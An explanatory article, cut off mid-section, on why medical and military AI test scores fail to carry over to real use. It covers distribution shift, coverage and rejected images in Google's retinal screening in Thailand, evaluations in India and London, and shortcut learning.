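# Why AI test results often fail to carry over to hospitals and battlefields

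## What a test score measures

A Google system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes, was more than 90% accurate in tests. In Thai clinics, it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs that nurses took and gave no result for them, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review.

Such gaps are a general problem in applied machine learning. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 82 studies, reports that medical imaging models frequently fail when they move to other hospitals, scanners or groups of patients. Armed forces have the same problem with automatic target recognition, software that finds and classifies military objects in sensor data. People still rely heavily on test scores. When the Thai clinics tried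 Google's system, the rules for approving medical AI in the United States and Europe focused mainly on accuracy and did not require proof that patients fared better.

### From a test set to the field

A system of this kind starts as a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers collect examples, such as retinal photographs, and specialists label each one according to whether it shows disease that needs a referral. During training, an algorithm runs the photographs through the function, compares each output with the label and adjusts the values to reduce the mismatch. A function that flexible can memorise its examples, so developers keep some labelled photographs out of training. These make up the test set, and the score is the system's success rate on them.

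Predicting results for next year's patients from those photographs is much like opinion polling. A pollster can learn about a whole country from 2,000 people if they are a random sample of it. Similarly, if test cases and field cases come independently from the same distribution, the test score is an unbiased estimate of the system's success rate in the field. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, call this condition the fundamental assumption behind most machine learning. With 2,000 test cases and a score of 95%, the usual margin of error is about one percentage point, and with 200,000 cases it is a tenth of that. But the margin covers only random sampling error. If the field cases come from a different distribution, a bigger test set gives a more precise estimate of the success rate on cases like those in the test, which may differ from the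 rate in the field.

The data a model receives in the field often differ from the data used to test it. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, developers train and test most models before deploying them, and the models do not learn in the field. Field data can include sensor noise, dropouts, and the effects of faulty equipment and the environment, and theory offers little guidance on how a model will behave with such data.

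A score also depends on who decided the right answers. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues ran Google's algorithm on photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. It caught 96.8% of the referable cases, against 73.4% for the local graders. A panel of retinal specialists supplied the reference answers, but mostly for photographs on which the algorithm and the grader disagreed. When the panel checked a random 5% of the photographs on which the two had agreed, and the team extrapolated from that sample to the rest, the algorithm's figure fell to 86.2% and the graders' to 61.1%. The algorithm and the photographs were the same, so its score fell by more than ten points because the labels had been checked more thoroughly.

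### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, combines things a clinic would want to know separately. The table follows 1,000 hypothetical patients through a screening system that can reject a poor photograph.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 72 | 32 | 104 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 678 | 686 |
| No answer | 40 | 170 | 210 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

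Coverage is the share of inputs for which the system gives an answer instead of refusing. Here it answers for 790 of 1,000 patients, or 0.79. The other three measures use only those 790 patients. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease that the system flags, 72 of 80, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease that it leaves unflagged, 678 of 710, or 0.95. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, 72 of 104, or 0.69. It would be lower if the disease were rarer.

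Accuracy on the answered cases is 750 of 790, about 95%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answered "no disease" would get 710 of the 790 right, about 90%, while missing everyone who has the disease.

Refusals also affect sensitivity. Forty of the 120 ill patients got no answer, so the system flagged 72 of 120, or 0.60. Among the 80 who got an answer, it flagged 0.90. Both figures are legitimate, but a reader has to know which one a test report gives. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues calculated theirs on gradable images, meaning images good enough to assess for disease. Of 29,943 images, they left out 4,595 that the grader, the algorithm or both had deemed ungradable, and they acknowledged that these exclusions may have inflated the algorithm's performance.

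### Three kinds of shift

Write x for an input, such as an image, and y for the right answer. The joint distribution P(x,y) gives the probability of each combination of image and answer in the test data, and it splits in two ways:

P(x,y) = P(y|x)P(x) = P(x|y)P(y)

Here P(x) is how often each image appears, and P(y|x) is the chance of each answer given the image. P(y) is how common the disease or target is, and P(x|y) describes what diseased or healthy eyes look like. Q stands for the same quantities in the field. Distribution shift is any difference between P(x,y) and Q(x,y), and its kinds differ in which of these quantities change and which stay the same.

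Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for a given input does not (Q(x) ≠ P(x), but Q(y|x) = P(y|x)). For example, a clinic might replace its retinal camera with one whose pictures have a yellow cast. A specialist would grade any given yellow picture exactly as before, but yellow pictures used to be rare and are now the norm. Similarly, an army might train a tank detector on desert footage and then fly it over forest, where the tanks stand under branches. Half-hidden tanks are still tanks, but the test set contained hardly any pictures of them. The system gets worse even though no right answer has changed, because training produces only an approximation of P(y|x), which can be good where examples were plentiful and nearly arbitrary where they were scarce. González and colleagues describe this failure, in which regions of the input space that training barely covered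 become common in use.

Prevalence shift uses the other factorisation. The share of cases with the disease or target changes, Q(y) ≠ P(y), while such cases look the same as before, Q(x|y) = P(x|y). A hospital might test its software on eye-clinic patients, a third of whom have retinopathy, and then use it to screen everyone with diabetes, a twentieth of whom have it. If diseased retinas look alike in both groups, this is pure prevalence shift. The same shift occurs when half of a detector's test pictures show a missile launcher but only one in 10,000 does on patrol. Common causes, according to *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), include how developers select their samples and the season. In the Thai data, referable retinopathy ranged from about 6% in one health region to about 32% in another, though the second region contributed only 100 patients.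 Sensitivity and specificity depend only on P(x|y), so a pure prevalence shift changes predictive value but leaves them the same.

Under concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes, so Q(y|x) ≠ P(y|x) while Q(x) = P(x). Suppose a health ministry decides that patients with mild retinopathy, who used to wait for next year's check, now need a referral. The patients and their photographs are the same as last month, but many of the labels are out of date. Similarly, if an army captures several dozen enemy tanks and drives them along the same roads, a silhouette that always meant "hostile" now means it only some of the time. Someone has to check the answers to discover either shift, because the images have not changed.

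The condition Q(x) = P(x) separates concept shift from prevalence shift, which usually changes P(y|x) as well, as González and colleagues point out. Suppose a faint spot is nine times as common in diseased retinas as in healthy ones. If a tenth of the patients are ill, a picture with that spot means even odds of disease. If half are ill, the odds are nine to one, although neither the disease nor its definition has changed. Abdelsamea and colleagues define concept shift by the change in P(y|x) alone, which would include such cases. González and colleagues and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) exclude them by also holding P(x) fixed.

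Prevalence shift can also fit the definition of covariate shift. If every image settled the diagnosis beyond doubt, a change in prevalence would alter P(x) but not P(y|x). González and colleagues separate the two by requiring that P(x|y) also change under covariate shift. They list eight names in the literature for prevalence shift, including "prior probability shift", "label shift" and "target shift".

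### A new scanner and sicker patients

Suppose a hospital buys a system that tested well elsewhere, runs it on a new scanner, and treats sicker patients than the test hospital did. Disease is more common there, so P(y) changes. It is also more advanced, and the scanner renders all tissue a little differently, so P(x|y) changes, which rules out a pure prevalence shift. P(x) changes for all of these reasons, which rules out concept shift in the strict sense. P(y|x) probably changes too, because an ambiguous image now more often belongs to someone who is ill, and perhaps because a shade of grey that indicated fluid on the old scanner doesn't on the new one. That would rule out a pure covariate shift, so none of the three definitions would fit.

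Shifts that happen together can also mask each other. Suppose that on the old scanner the system catches 80% of early cases and 98% of advanced ones, and that the test hospital has equal numbers of each. Its sensitivity there is 0.89. The new scanner lowers the two rates to 70% and 96%. But four in five of the new hospital's cases are advanced, so overall sensitivity rises to 0.91 even though the system has become worse at detecting both early and advanced cases.

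These numbers are invented, but this kind of mixture is common. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) compares models across public collections of chest X-rays and across collections of retinal photographs. In both comparisons, scanner, prevalence and population all change at once. A change of population alone can alter both how images look and how often each finding occurs, because age and other patient characteristics affect both (*From Adults to Children*, 2026). *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) reports criticism that assuming covariate shift alone or label shift alone is too narrow for common tasks, and analyses a type of shift that comprises both.

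Researchers can still try to estimate how much each cause contributes to a drop in performance. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) does this for software that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans, using 53 patients, four imaging centres and seven annotators. The share attributed to each cause depends on which cause is changed first, so the team averaged over every possible order. When the software moved to another centre's images, they estimated that the way the centre had made the images lowered its overlap score (from 0 to 100) by 6.5 points and that annotation lowered it by 2.6. When they instead scored the software against a different annotator's outlines, the estimates were 7.4 points for annotation and 1.6 for imaging. The spread around each figure was wider than the figure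 itself (6.5 ± 9.1 points, for instance), so the figures are more useful as hints about where to look than as measurements. They were this uncertain even though the team had designed the experiments to isolate one cause at a time.

### From a right answer to a right action

Even if field cases matched the test set perfectly, a gap would remain between test scores and results in the field, because a test of this kind scores only the system's answer, and a person then has to act on it. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised trial in which people consulted chatbots about medical conditions. The chatbots named the right condition 95% of the time when given complete cases written by doctors, 83% with patients' own wording, and 64% in back-and-forth conversation. In the trial itself, where real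 users made the final decision, the figure was 34%.

A better test set could reproduce the conditions behind the drop from 95% to 64%. Raman and colleagues attribute the remaining 30 points to what happens between the chatbot's output and the user's decision, which researchers can learn about only by studying users. They add that the breakdown is approximate, that each step's share depends on the order of the steps, and that the numbers may not apply to other settings.

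For a system that can refuse an input, a simplified chain looks like this:

chance of the right action at once = coverage × accuracy on answered cases × chance that the user acts rightly

If a system gives an answer for 79% of patients, 95% of those answers are correct, and the right action follows at once from 80% of the correct answers, the result is 0.79 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.60. Of 1,000 patients, 790 get an answer, about 750 get a correct one, and for about 600 the right action follows at once. These figures are illustrative, and the 0.80 is a guess. The 0.79 is consistent with the system in Thailand, which rejected more than a fifth of images. The 0.95 is close to the 94.7% accuracy for vision-threatening disease in *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later study in the Thai screening programme.

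Because the factors multiply, the other factors limit how much a better algorithm can improve the result. An algorithm that never erred on an answered case would raise the result from 0.60 to 0.63. Raising coverage to 0.95 would bring it to 0.72, if nothing else changed.

The chain is too harsh in some ways. It counts every refused patient as a failure, though a nurse may take another photograph or a specialist may read the first one later. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, describes how Google's team changed its study protocol in Thailand so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images, replacing automatic referral for every such patient. If two-thirds of the 210 refused patients got the right care in one of these ways, the eventual figure would be 0.74. The chain also ignores cases where a nurse overrules a wrong answer, and it treats a missed case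 and a false alarm as equally bad.

The three factors are not independent either. Their product is exact if someone measures all three on the same patients, each among those who got through the previous step. It is a guess when the numbers come from separate studies, or when someone raises one factor and assumes the others won't change. Raising coverage is especially likely to lower accuracy. If a developer lets the system accept blurrier photographs, accuracy on the answered cases will probably fall because the added photographs are the difficult ones, so 0.72 is optimistic. A strict quality threshold protects accuracy but leaves more patients without an answer. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) found a tension in Thailand between the image quality the model's thresholds required and the quality that clinics with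 few resources could produce.

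## Rejected images in Google's retinal screening

When Google's retinal system graded a photograph, it was nearly as accurate in clinics as it had been in tests. Most of the problems in Thailand came from the photographs it rejected, and from clinics that had little time to deal with rejections, retakes and slow uploads. A more accurate algorithm would have done little for patients whose photographs it never graded.

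### Tests on stored photographs

The system goes back to a 2016 study by Gulshan and colleagues, who tested a neural network on two collections of retinal photographs. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* (Srinivasan, Surya and colleagues, 2022) reports that the network had a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 93.4% on one collection, and 96.1% and 93.9% on the other. Because these were stored photographs, no patients were waiting for results, and rejecting a photograph inconvenienced no one.

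In the 2019 Thai validation, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues also used stored photographs, taken from the national screening programme's archives. The algorithm's sensitivity was 96.8%, and its specificity was 95.6%, slightly below the local graders' 98.0%. For each photograph, the network produced a number between 0 and 1 for every level of disease and another for whether the photograph was gradable, which a threshold converted to a yes or no. The study excluded the 15% of photographs that either the algorithm or the local grader classed as ungradable. The team had allowed for 20% when planning the study.

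The adjusted sensitivity of 86.2% also excludes these photographs. The adjustment accounted only for unchecked labels, not for the inflation that Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues thought the exclusions might have caused.

The 2019 data suggest that the algorithm judged image quality better than the graders did. When specialists reviewed a sample of photographs on which the algorithm and the grader had disagreed about gradability, they sided with the algorithm 71% of the time. But the specialists were deciding only whether each photograph was good enough to grade, and did not have to consider how a rejection would affect the patient.

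Srinivasan and colleagues later sorted 19,408 photographs from the Thai data by camera. All came from cameras that photograph the retina through an undilated pupil. About 21% were ungradable by the specialists' standard, but the share ranged from 6% with one model to 43% with another. (These percentages are calculated from the paper's counts.) The camera with the highest share had the lowest resolution, at 2 megapixels, but resolution doesn't fully explain the differences, since 22% of the photographs from an 18-megapixel camera were also ungradable. The cameras were also used on different patients, so some of the variation may not be due to the equipment.

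On the gradable photographs, the algorithm's sensitivity stayed between 90% and 99% across the eight camera types, and its specificity between 93% and 98%. The share of photographs that were gradable varied much more, falling by 37 percentage points from the best camera to the worst. The archive data therefore already showed that coverage could be a problem, but the accuracy figures did not reflect this because they excluded ungradable photographs.

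### Eleven clinics

Thailand had good reason to try the system. About 4.5 million people there have diabetes, and Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues count 1,500 ophthalmologists, half of them in Bangkok. Most of the patients live 100 kilometres or more from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually practise. The national programme aimed to screen at least 60% of people with diabetes but was reaching fewer than half each year, partly because it lacked trained graders.

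Under the existing routine, a nurse photographed the patient's eyes, assessed the images and sent them to an ophthalmologist, who was usually off-site. Beede and colleagues report that nurses emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks and typically received answers one to two weeks later. For photographs that looked abnormal, some nurses used instant messaging, which usually brought an answer within days and sometimes within hours. Most nurses felt able to spot the disease but not to say how severe it was. One said, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it."

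Google's system could in principle return a result in under ten minutes, before the patient left. Nurses hoped to learn from its grades. Several also hoped to use the grades as supporting evidence when doctors dismissed their readings.

The researchers visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai over eight months to observe and interview nurses. A separate study of the system's accuracy ran at the same time. Such fieldwork is useful for finding out why something goes wrong, but much less so for measuring how often it does or whether patients end up with better sight.

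Much of the problem came from poor lighting in some clinics, which affected the photographs. Nurses were also seeing dozens of patients an hour. Beede mentions blurs and dark areas, which can hide parts of the eye that the system needs to see to give a definite result. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, and under the original protocol each rejection meant a referral. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that staff told these patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. It also reports that some nurses spent time retaking or editing pictures in the hope that the system would accept them.

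Slow internet connections in several clinics also delayed screening, because the system sent every photograph to the cloud for grading. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours. No test on stored photographs could have detected this delay, because those photographs were already on the server.

Nurses were most frustrated when they believed that a rejected photograph showed no disease and that the trip was pointless. They may often have been right, as most people with diabetes have no referable retinopathy. But they could also have missed disease. The local graders in the 2019 study, who included nurses and technicians with at least two years' experience, missed about a quarter of the referable cases in photographs of acceptable quality. When a picture is half dark, a nurse can only judge the visible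 half, and the system rejected such pictures because there could be disease in the dark half.

When the system did work in these clinics, nurses could identify a positive case immediately and refer the patient sooner. Beede told MIT Technology Review that one nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

The team switched to having specialists review rejected photographs, which spared some patients an unnecessary trip. But this gave some of the work back to specialists, whose scarcity was the reason for trying the system, and these patients no longer got an immediate answer from the algorithm. Other options were to train nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases or to adapt the model to imperfect pictures.

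### Accuracy in use

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, published in 2022, reported the accuracy study in Thailand, which covered 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. For vision-threatening disease, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. The retina specialists who checked every photograph as a safety measure had a sensitivity of 84.8% and a nearly identical specificity.

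The 91.4% from 2022 can't be compared directly with the 96.8% from 2019 because the two figures cover different diseases. The 2019 figure is for moderate retinopathy or worse, while the 2022 study counted only severe or proliferative retinopathy and diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues also reported results for that narrower group, as did a later study of the same system in India, which allows a closer comparison.

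| Study | Source of photographs | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues | Thai archive, 2015 and 2017 | 93.6% | 98.2% |
| *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* | Nine Thai clinics, 2018–2020 | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Brant and colleagues | 45 Indian sites, 2019–2023 | 95.9% | 94.9% |

Sensitivity fell by about two points from the archive to the Thai clinics, well within the margin of error of the clinic figure (87.1% to 95.0%). Specificity fell by about three points, and that drop is probably real. The comparison is rough, because the first study counted photographs and the second counted patients, and different specialists decided the correct answers in each.

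The Indian figures, which are the best evidence on routine use, come from *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly sampled about 1% of the patients the system had screened over four and a half years of service with Aravind Eye Hospital, and ophthalmologists in the United States graded the photographs. Of 4,537 patients, 3,941 had gradable photographs. Among these, the system's sensitivity for severe or proliferative retinopathy was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%, but severe disease was so rare that only about half of the patients flagged as having it actually did. The system graded the few severe cases it missed as moderate, so all of those patients were still referred.

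These accuracy figures exclude the other 596 patients, 13% of the sample, just as the 2019 figures excluded the ungradable photographs. Google was also involved in all three studies and funded the 2022 one jointly with Rajavithi Hospital in Bangkok. Still, the results are consistent across two countries and several years, and the algorithm's accuracy doesn't seem to have dropped sharply outside the laboratory. Google has since licensed the model to three partners in India and Thailand, which aim to provide 6 million free screenings over ten years, according to Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*.

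There is much less evidence on how the rest of the process performed. In the 2022 study, 2,412 patients (31.5%) received a referral, but this total combines retinopathy, macular oedema, ungradable images and poor eyesight. In a commentary published with the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) describe the hoped-for benefits, including more patients acting on referrals they receive on the spot and less work for graders, as "implied but unproven". They add that even if a system led to more screening and better attendance, the specialist care patients then need might not be available.

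Other companies' systems have had more trouble with accuracy itself. The University of Washington's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently* reports that researchers tested seven algorithms from five companies on photographs from nearly 24,000 American veterans and found that the algorithms performed worse than their makers claimed. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%.

The wider literature is more favourable. *Real-World Prospective Validation and Economic Evaluation of Deep Learning-based Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (Ran, Ding and colleagues, 2025) pooled 47 studies that had tested such systems on new patients. For referable retinopathy, the pooled probability that a system would score a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it was 0.959 (guessing would give 0.5). But this measure needs a score for every patient, so patients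 whose photographs the system rejected are either left out or given an arbitrary score. Performance also depended on whether a study controlled image quality and whether staff dilated the patients' pupils, which suggests that the photography affects the results considerably.

### What a rejection threshold does

Machine learning researchers call a system that may decline to answer a selective predictor. Let q(x) be the score that the system gives photograph x for quality, and let t be the threshold. The system grades the photograph if q(x) is at least t and rejects it otherwise. Two quantities then describe its behaviour:

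coverage = P(q(x) ≥ t)

selective error = P(wrong answer | q(x) ≥ t)

Raising t either lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged. It reduces the selective error if the system would have got the newly excluded photographs wrong more often than those that remain. This is the case with a good quality score, so the developer can trade coverage for accuracy by raising t.

This helps explain how accuracy could hold steady in the clinics while coverage fell. Suppose that 5% of photographs in a tidy collection fall below the threshold, and 21% do in a badly lit clinic. The photographs above the threshold are still fairly clear, so the system grades them about as well as before. The change in lighting is a covariate shift, and without a threshold it would have produced more wrong answers. With a threshold, many of those wrong answers become refusals, which at least alert the nurse that something is wrong.

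How strict should a threshold be? Say that a wrong answer does harm C, a rejection does harm R, and the system has a chance e of being wrong about a particular photograph. Grading it does less expected harm than rejecting it when

e × C < R, or e < R/C

If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as a rejection, the system should grade a photograph whenever its chance of error is below 5%. If a rejection means a lost day's wages and a long bus ride for the patient, a wrong answer may be only ten times as bad, and the limit rises to 10%. In a clinic with an ophthalmologist down the corridor, a rejection does little harm, so a stricter threshold makes sense. A single threshold is therefore unlikely to suit every clinic. A test score that leaves out rejected photographs counts rejections as harmless. A developer who chose the threshold to maximise such a score would reject every photograph that was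 even slightly doubtful.

A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on the rejected patients. In a group of 1,000 patients, 10% have referable disease. The system rejects images from 21% of the patients, whether or not they have the disease, and grades the rest with a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.96.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 77 | 28 | 105 |
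| Rejected | 21 | 189 | 210 |
| Cleared | 2 | 683 | 685 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If the clinic refers every rejected patient, it makes 315 referrals, and 210 of them are because of the photograph. Of the 900 people without the disease, only 683 go home without a referral, so specificity for the whole group is about 76%. If instead none of the rejected patients turns up for the appointment, the 21 with disease go undetected and sensitivity for the whole group is about 77%. Both figures are compatible with an algorithm that scores 97% and 96% in a test report. (That 315 in 1,000 equals the 31.5% in the 2022 study is a coincidence. The study's figure includes people referred for poor eyesight, and its summary doesn't say how many referrals were due to the photographs.)

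Reality will usually lie somewhere between these extremes. If a share a of the rejected patients with disease attend, and the specialist misses none of them, then

overall sensitivity = 0.79 × 0.97 + 0.21 × a

If half of them attend, this comes to 87%. Their attendance adds 10.5 percentage points, while a perfect algorithm would add at most 2.4.

The example treats the 21% as a share of patients, but the figure from Thailand is a share of images. With one photograph per eye, between 21% and 42% of patients would have at least one rejection before any retakes. The example also assumes that rejection is unrelated to disease, which is doubtful. In the Thai data that Srinivasan and colleagues analysed, patients with ungradable photographs were 66 years old on average, against 58 for the others, and had worse eyesight. If 15% of the rejected patients had the disease and none of them attended,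 with the total number of patients with the disease still at 100, overall sensitivity would be 66%.

A referral for a bad photograph can still be useful. Cataract, a clouding of the lens, is a common cause of unclear retinal photographs, and a patient with a cataract may well need an eye doctor anyway. Some of the 189 people counted as needless referrals in the example would be in this position. Human-run programmes also treat ungradable photographs as a warning. In England, a senior grader reviews them and decides whether the patient should go to a hospital eye clinic.

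### A system that rejected almost nothing

A system can also fail by accepting photographs that it should refuse. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues first compared three commercial algorithms on 250 people with diabetes in and around Chandigarh, in northern India (*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, 2025). Specificity ranged from 14% to 96%. The algorithm with the lowest specificity flagged 89% of eyes, though the human grader found retinopathy in only about 27%. The paper's abstract gives a sensitivity range of 60% to 80%, but its discussion gives an upper end of 97.7%, which fits better with an algorithm that flagged so many eyes.

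The researchers chose the algorithm that performed best overall, with a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 96% for any retinopathy. Its developer spent four months retraining it, partly so that it could grade severity and recommend referrals. An optometrist then used it on 343 patients at a community health centre in Punjab.

The algorithm there accepted 99.5% of eyes. Human graders considered 50 of the 686 eyes ungradable, and the algorithm rejected only four of these. Twenty-one of the 50 had cataracts, and it accepted all of them. Its coverage was far better than that of Google's system, but it graded 46 eyes that the human graders considered ungradable, and the optometrist could not have identified those eyes from its output.

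On the eyes that humans could grade, the algorithm had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 98% for referable retinopathy, but it found only about a quarter of the cases of macular oedema. The paper also reports a sensitivity of 99.6% for retinopathy of any severity. This can't be right, because the algorithm flagged 124 eyes and the reference graders found retinopathy in 189, so it caught at most about two-thirds of them. Sensitivity and specificity seem to have been swapped in the table. Switching them back gives a sensitivity of 64.7%, which matches the counts and is slightly lower than before the retraining. The paper's claim that retraining greatly improved detection probably rests on this error.

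The team had more success with the photographs. Uncontrolled lighting and power problems had made 26% of the images ungradable, close to the share in Thailand. The researchers set up darkrooms with sealed windows and had patients sit in the dark for at least two minutes, which widens the pupils without drops. They also improved the equipment and the seating. They reported that 95.6% of images were then gradable. Because they made these changes together, the study can't isolate the effect of the darkrooms. But the result does suggest that a clinic can avoid many rejected images by improving the room, without loosening its image-quality threshold.

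Even a correct referral achieved little in Punjab. Of 64 patients whom the centre referred, the researchers reached 28 by telephone a month later, and nine of these had followed the advice to see an ophthalmologist. According to the paper, five of the nine had gone to places that offered no eye care. Eleven of the other 19 said that it was harvest season. In the illustrative example, 98 of the 100 people with disease get a referral if every rejected patient is referred. About 14 of them would follow it up at a rate of nine in 64, and about 31 at nine in 28, the rate among those reached. Under either assumption, missed appointments would keep far more patients from treatment than the algorithm's errors would. Ran and colleagues also found that in middle-income countries the cost-effectiveness of such screening depended in part on whether patients complied.

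### Counting refusals in London

A test's score can include rejected photographs. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, ran eight commercial systems on about 200,000 consecutive screening visits in north-east London to see whether software could do the first round of grading and pass only suspicious cases to people. They counted a refusal or a technical failure as a positive result, because either would send the photographs to a human grader. A refusal in this setup takes some of the grader's time but doesn't require the patient to travel.

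Sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 83.7% to 98.7% across the eight systems. Among visits where the human graders had found no retinopathy, the systems flagged between 4.3% and 61.4%. All eight had sensitivities above 95% for serious disease, both moderate-to-severe and proliferative retinopathy. The cases they missed were mostly mild retinopathy with signs of disease at the centre of the retina.

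These sensitivities exclude visits that the human graders ultimately judged ungradable. When the researchers counted those visits as cases a system should flag, sensitivity fell for all eight systems. MONA's fell from 84.2% to 75.2%, and was 59.1% among patients aged 75 or over. EyeArt's fell only from 98.2% to 97.8%.

Trained graders judged the photographs from about 5,600 visits, or 3% of the total, too poor to grade. The published totals imply that EyeArt flagged or refused roughly 96% of these visits and MONA roughly 36%, so MONA gave an all-clear on nearly two-thirds of them. Many of those eyes may have been healthy, and MONA also had the fewest false alarms of the eight systems. But MONA, which was already certified for sale in Europe, showed the same weakness seen in Punjab, and an accuracy figure for gradable photographs would not have shown it.

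The 3% is also much lower than the fifth or more in Thailand. London's staff dilate patients' pupils with drops before taking the photographs, and they work in a long-established programme with approved cameras. The patients and the standards for rejection also differ, so the drops can't explain the whole gap. Google's system was one of 25 invited to take part but not one of the eight that did, so there is no figure for how it would have handled London's ungradable visits.

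## Cues that exist only in the test data

A system can also fail on clear images if it has learned to rely on something other than signs of the disease. For example, if every X-ray from a hospital full of pneumonia patients has a small metal letter in one corner, a system trained on those X-rays may learn to look for the letter. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. It predicts the label in the data at hand but has no lasting link to the disease.

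### How a shortcut arises

Training adjusts a function f so that its average error on n labelled examples becomes small:

average error = [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)] / n

Here x is an image, y is its label, and L is the penalty for a wrong answer. Any feature of the image that tends to accompany the label can lower the average penalty, so training may use it even if it has nothing to do with the lungs. The test set is usually a random part of the same collection, so the metal letter accompanies pneumonia there too, and a system that relies on it scores well.

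In a made-up example, Hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 X-rays. Patients with pneumonia account for 900 of A's images and 100 of B's. A's scanner leaves a mark on every image and B's doesn't. A system labels every marked image "pneumonia", regardless of what the lungs look like.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (mark) | 900 | 100 | 900 of 1,000 |
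| Hospital B (no mark) | 100 | 900 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Pooled test | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,800 of 2,000 |
| Hospital C (no mark) | 500 | 500 | 500 of 1,000 |

In the pooled test, accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are all 90%. At Hospital C, where the scanner leaves no mark, the system labels every patient "no pneumonia". Its accuracy there is 50%, and it misses all 500 cases.

Training can favour the mark over real signs of disease. Suppose that a shadow on the lung appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of the others, at both hospitals. The shadow alone gives 80% accuracy. In the pooled data, a marked X-ray has odds of nine to one in favour of pneumonia. If there is no shadow, the odds fall by a factor of four, to 2.25 to one, and "pneumonia" is still the better answer. An unmarked X-ray with a shadow has odds of four to nine, so the better answer is still "no pneumonia". The most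 accurate yes-or-no rule for these data therefore ignores the shadow. A system that used only the shadow would be 80% accurate both in the pooled test and at Hospital C, while the mark system's accuracy would fall from 90% to 50%.

### The tank story

In the usual version of the best-known example of a shortcut, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network did perfectly on photographs held back from training, then failed on a new batch. The photographer had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the pictures of empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

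Two attempts to find a documented original of the tank story have failed. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay, collects versions going back to 1992. They differ on the decade, the army, the type of tank, and whether the cue was clouds, shadows or how the film was developed, and none leads back to a primary source. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called the story a "legend" when they told it in 1992. *Detecting Tanks*, a separate search, considered one military dataset as the source but ruled it out because the story was already in print in 1992.

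The essay suggests that the story grew out of a question at a conference in the early 1960s. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk about a network that detected tanks, and suggesting from the audience that it might only be telling bright pictures from dim ones. He didn't claim that anyone had checked. The speakers may have been Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs for the Army. Their 1964 paper mentions no such failure, and an earlier report from the project describes a processing step that removes overall brightness. If this was the network Fredkin heard about, it may have been unable to make that mistake.

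The essay also argues that the story exaggerates the danger. Developers now usually start with a network already trained on a huge and varied collection of photographs, which makes it less likely to rely on a crude cue like brightness, and they often apply such networks successfully in new settings. The essay suggests that if shortcuts were a serious and common problem, people would cite real cases instead of repeating a fiction. But medicine has well-documented cases, including some involving networks that began with this kind of varied training.

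### Pneumonia at three hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% at Indiana University's network. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. The labelling also differed, since an X-ray from Mount Sinai counted as positive even if the radiologist's report only raised pneumonia as a possibility.

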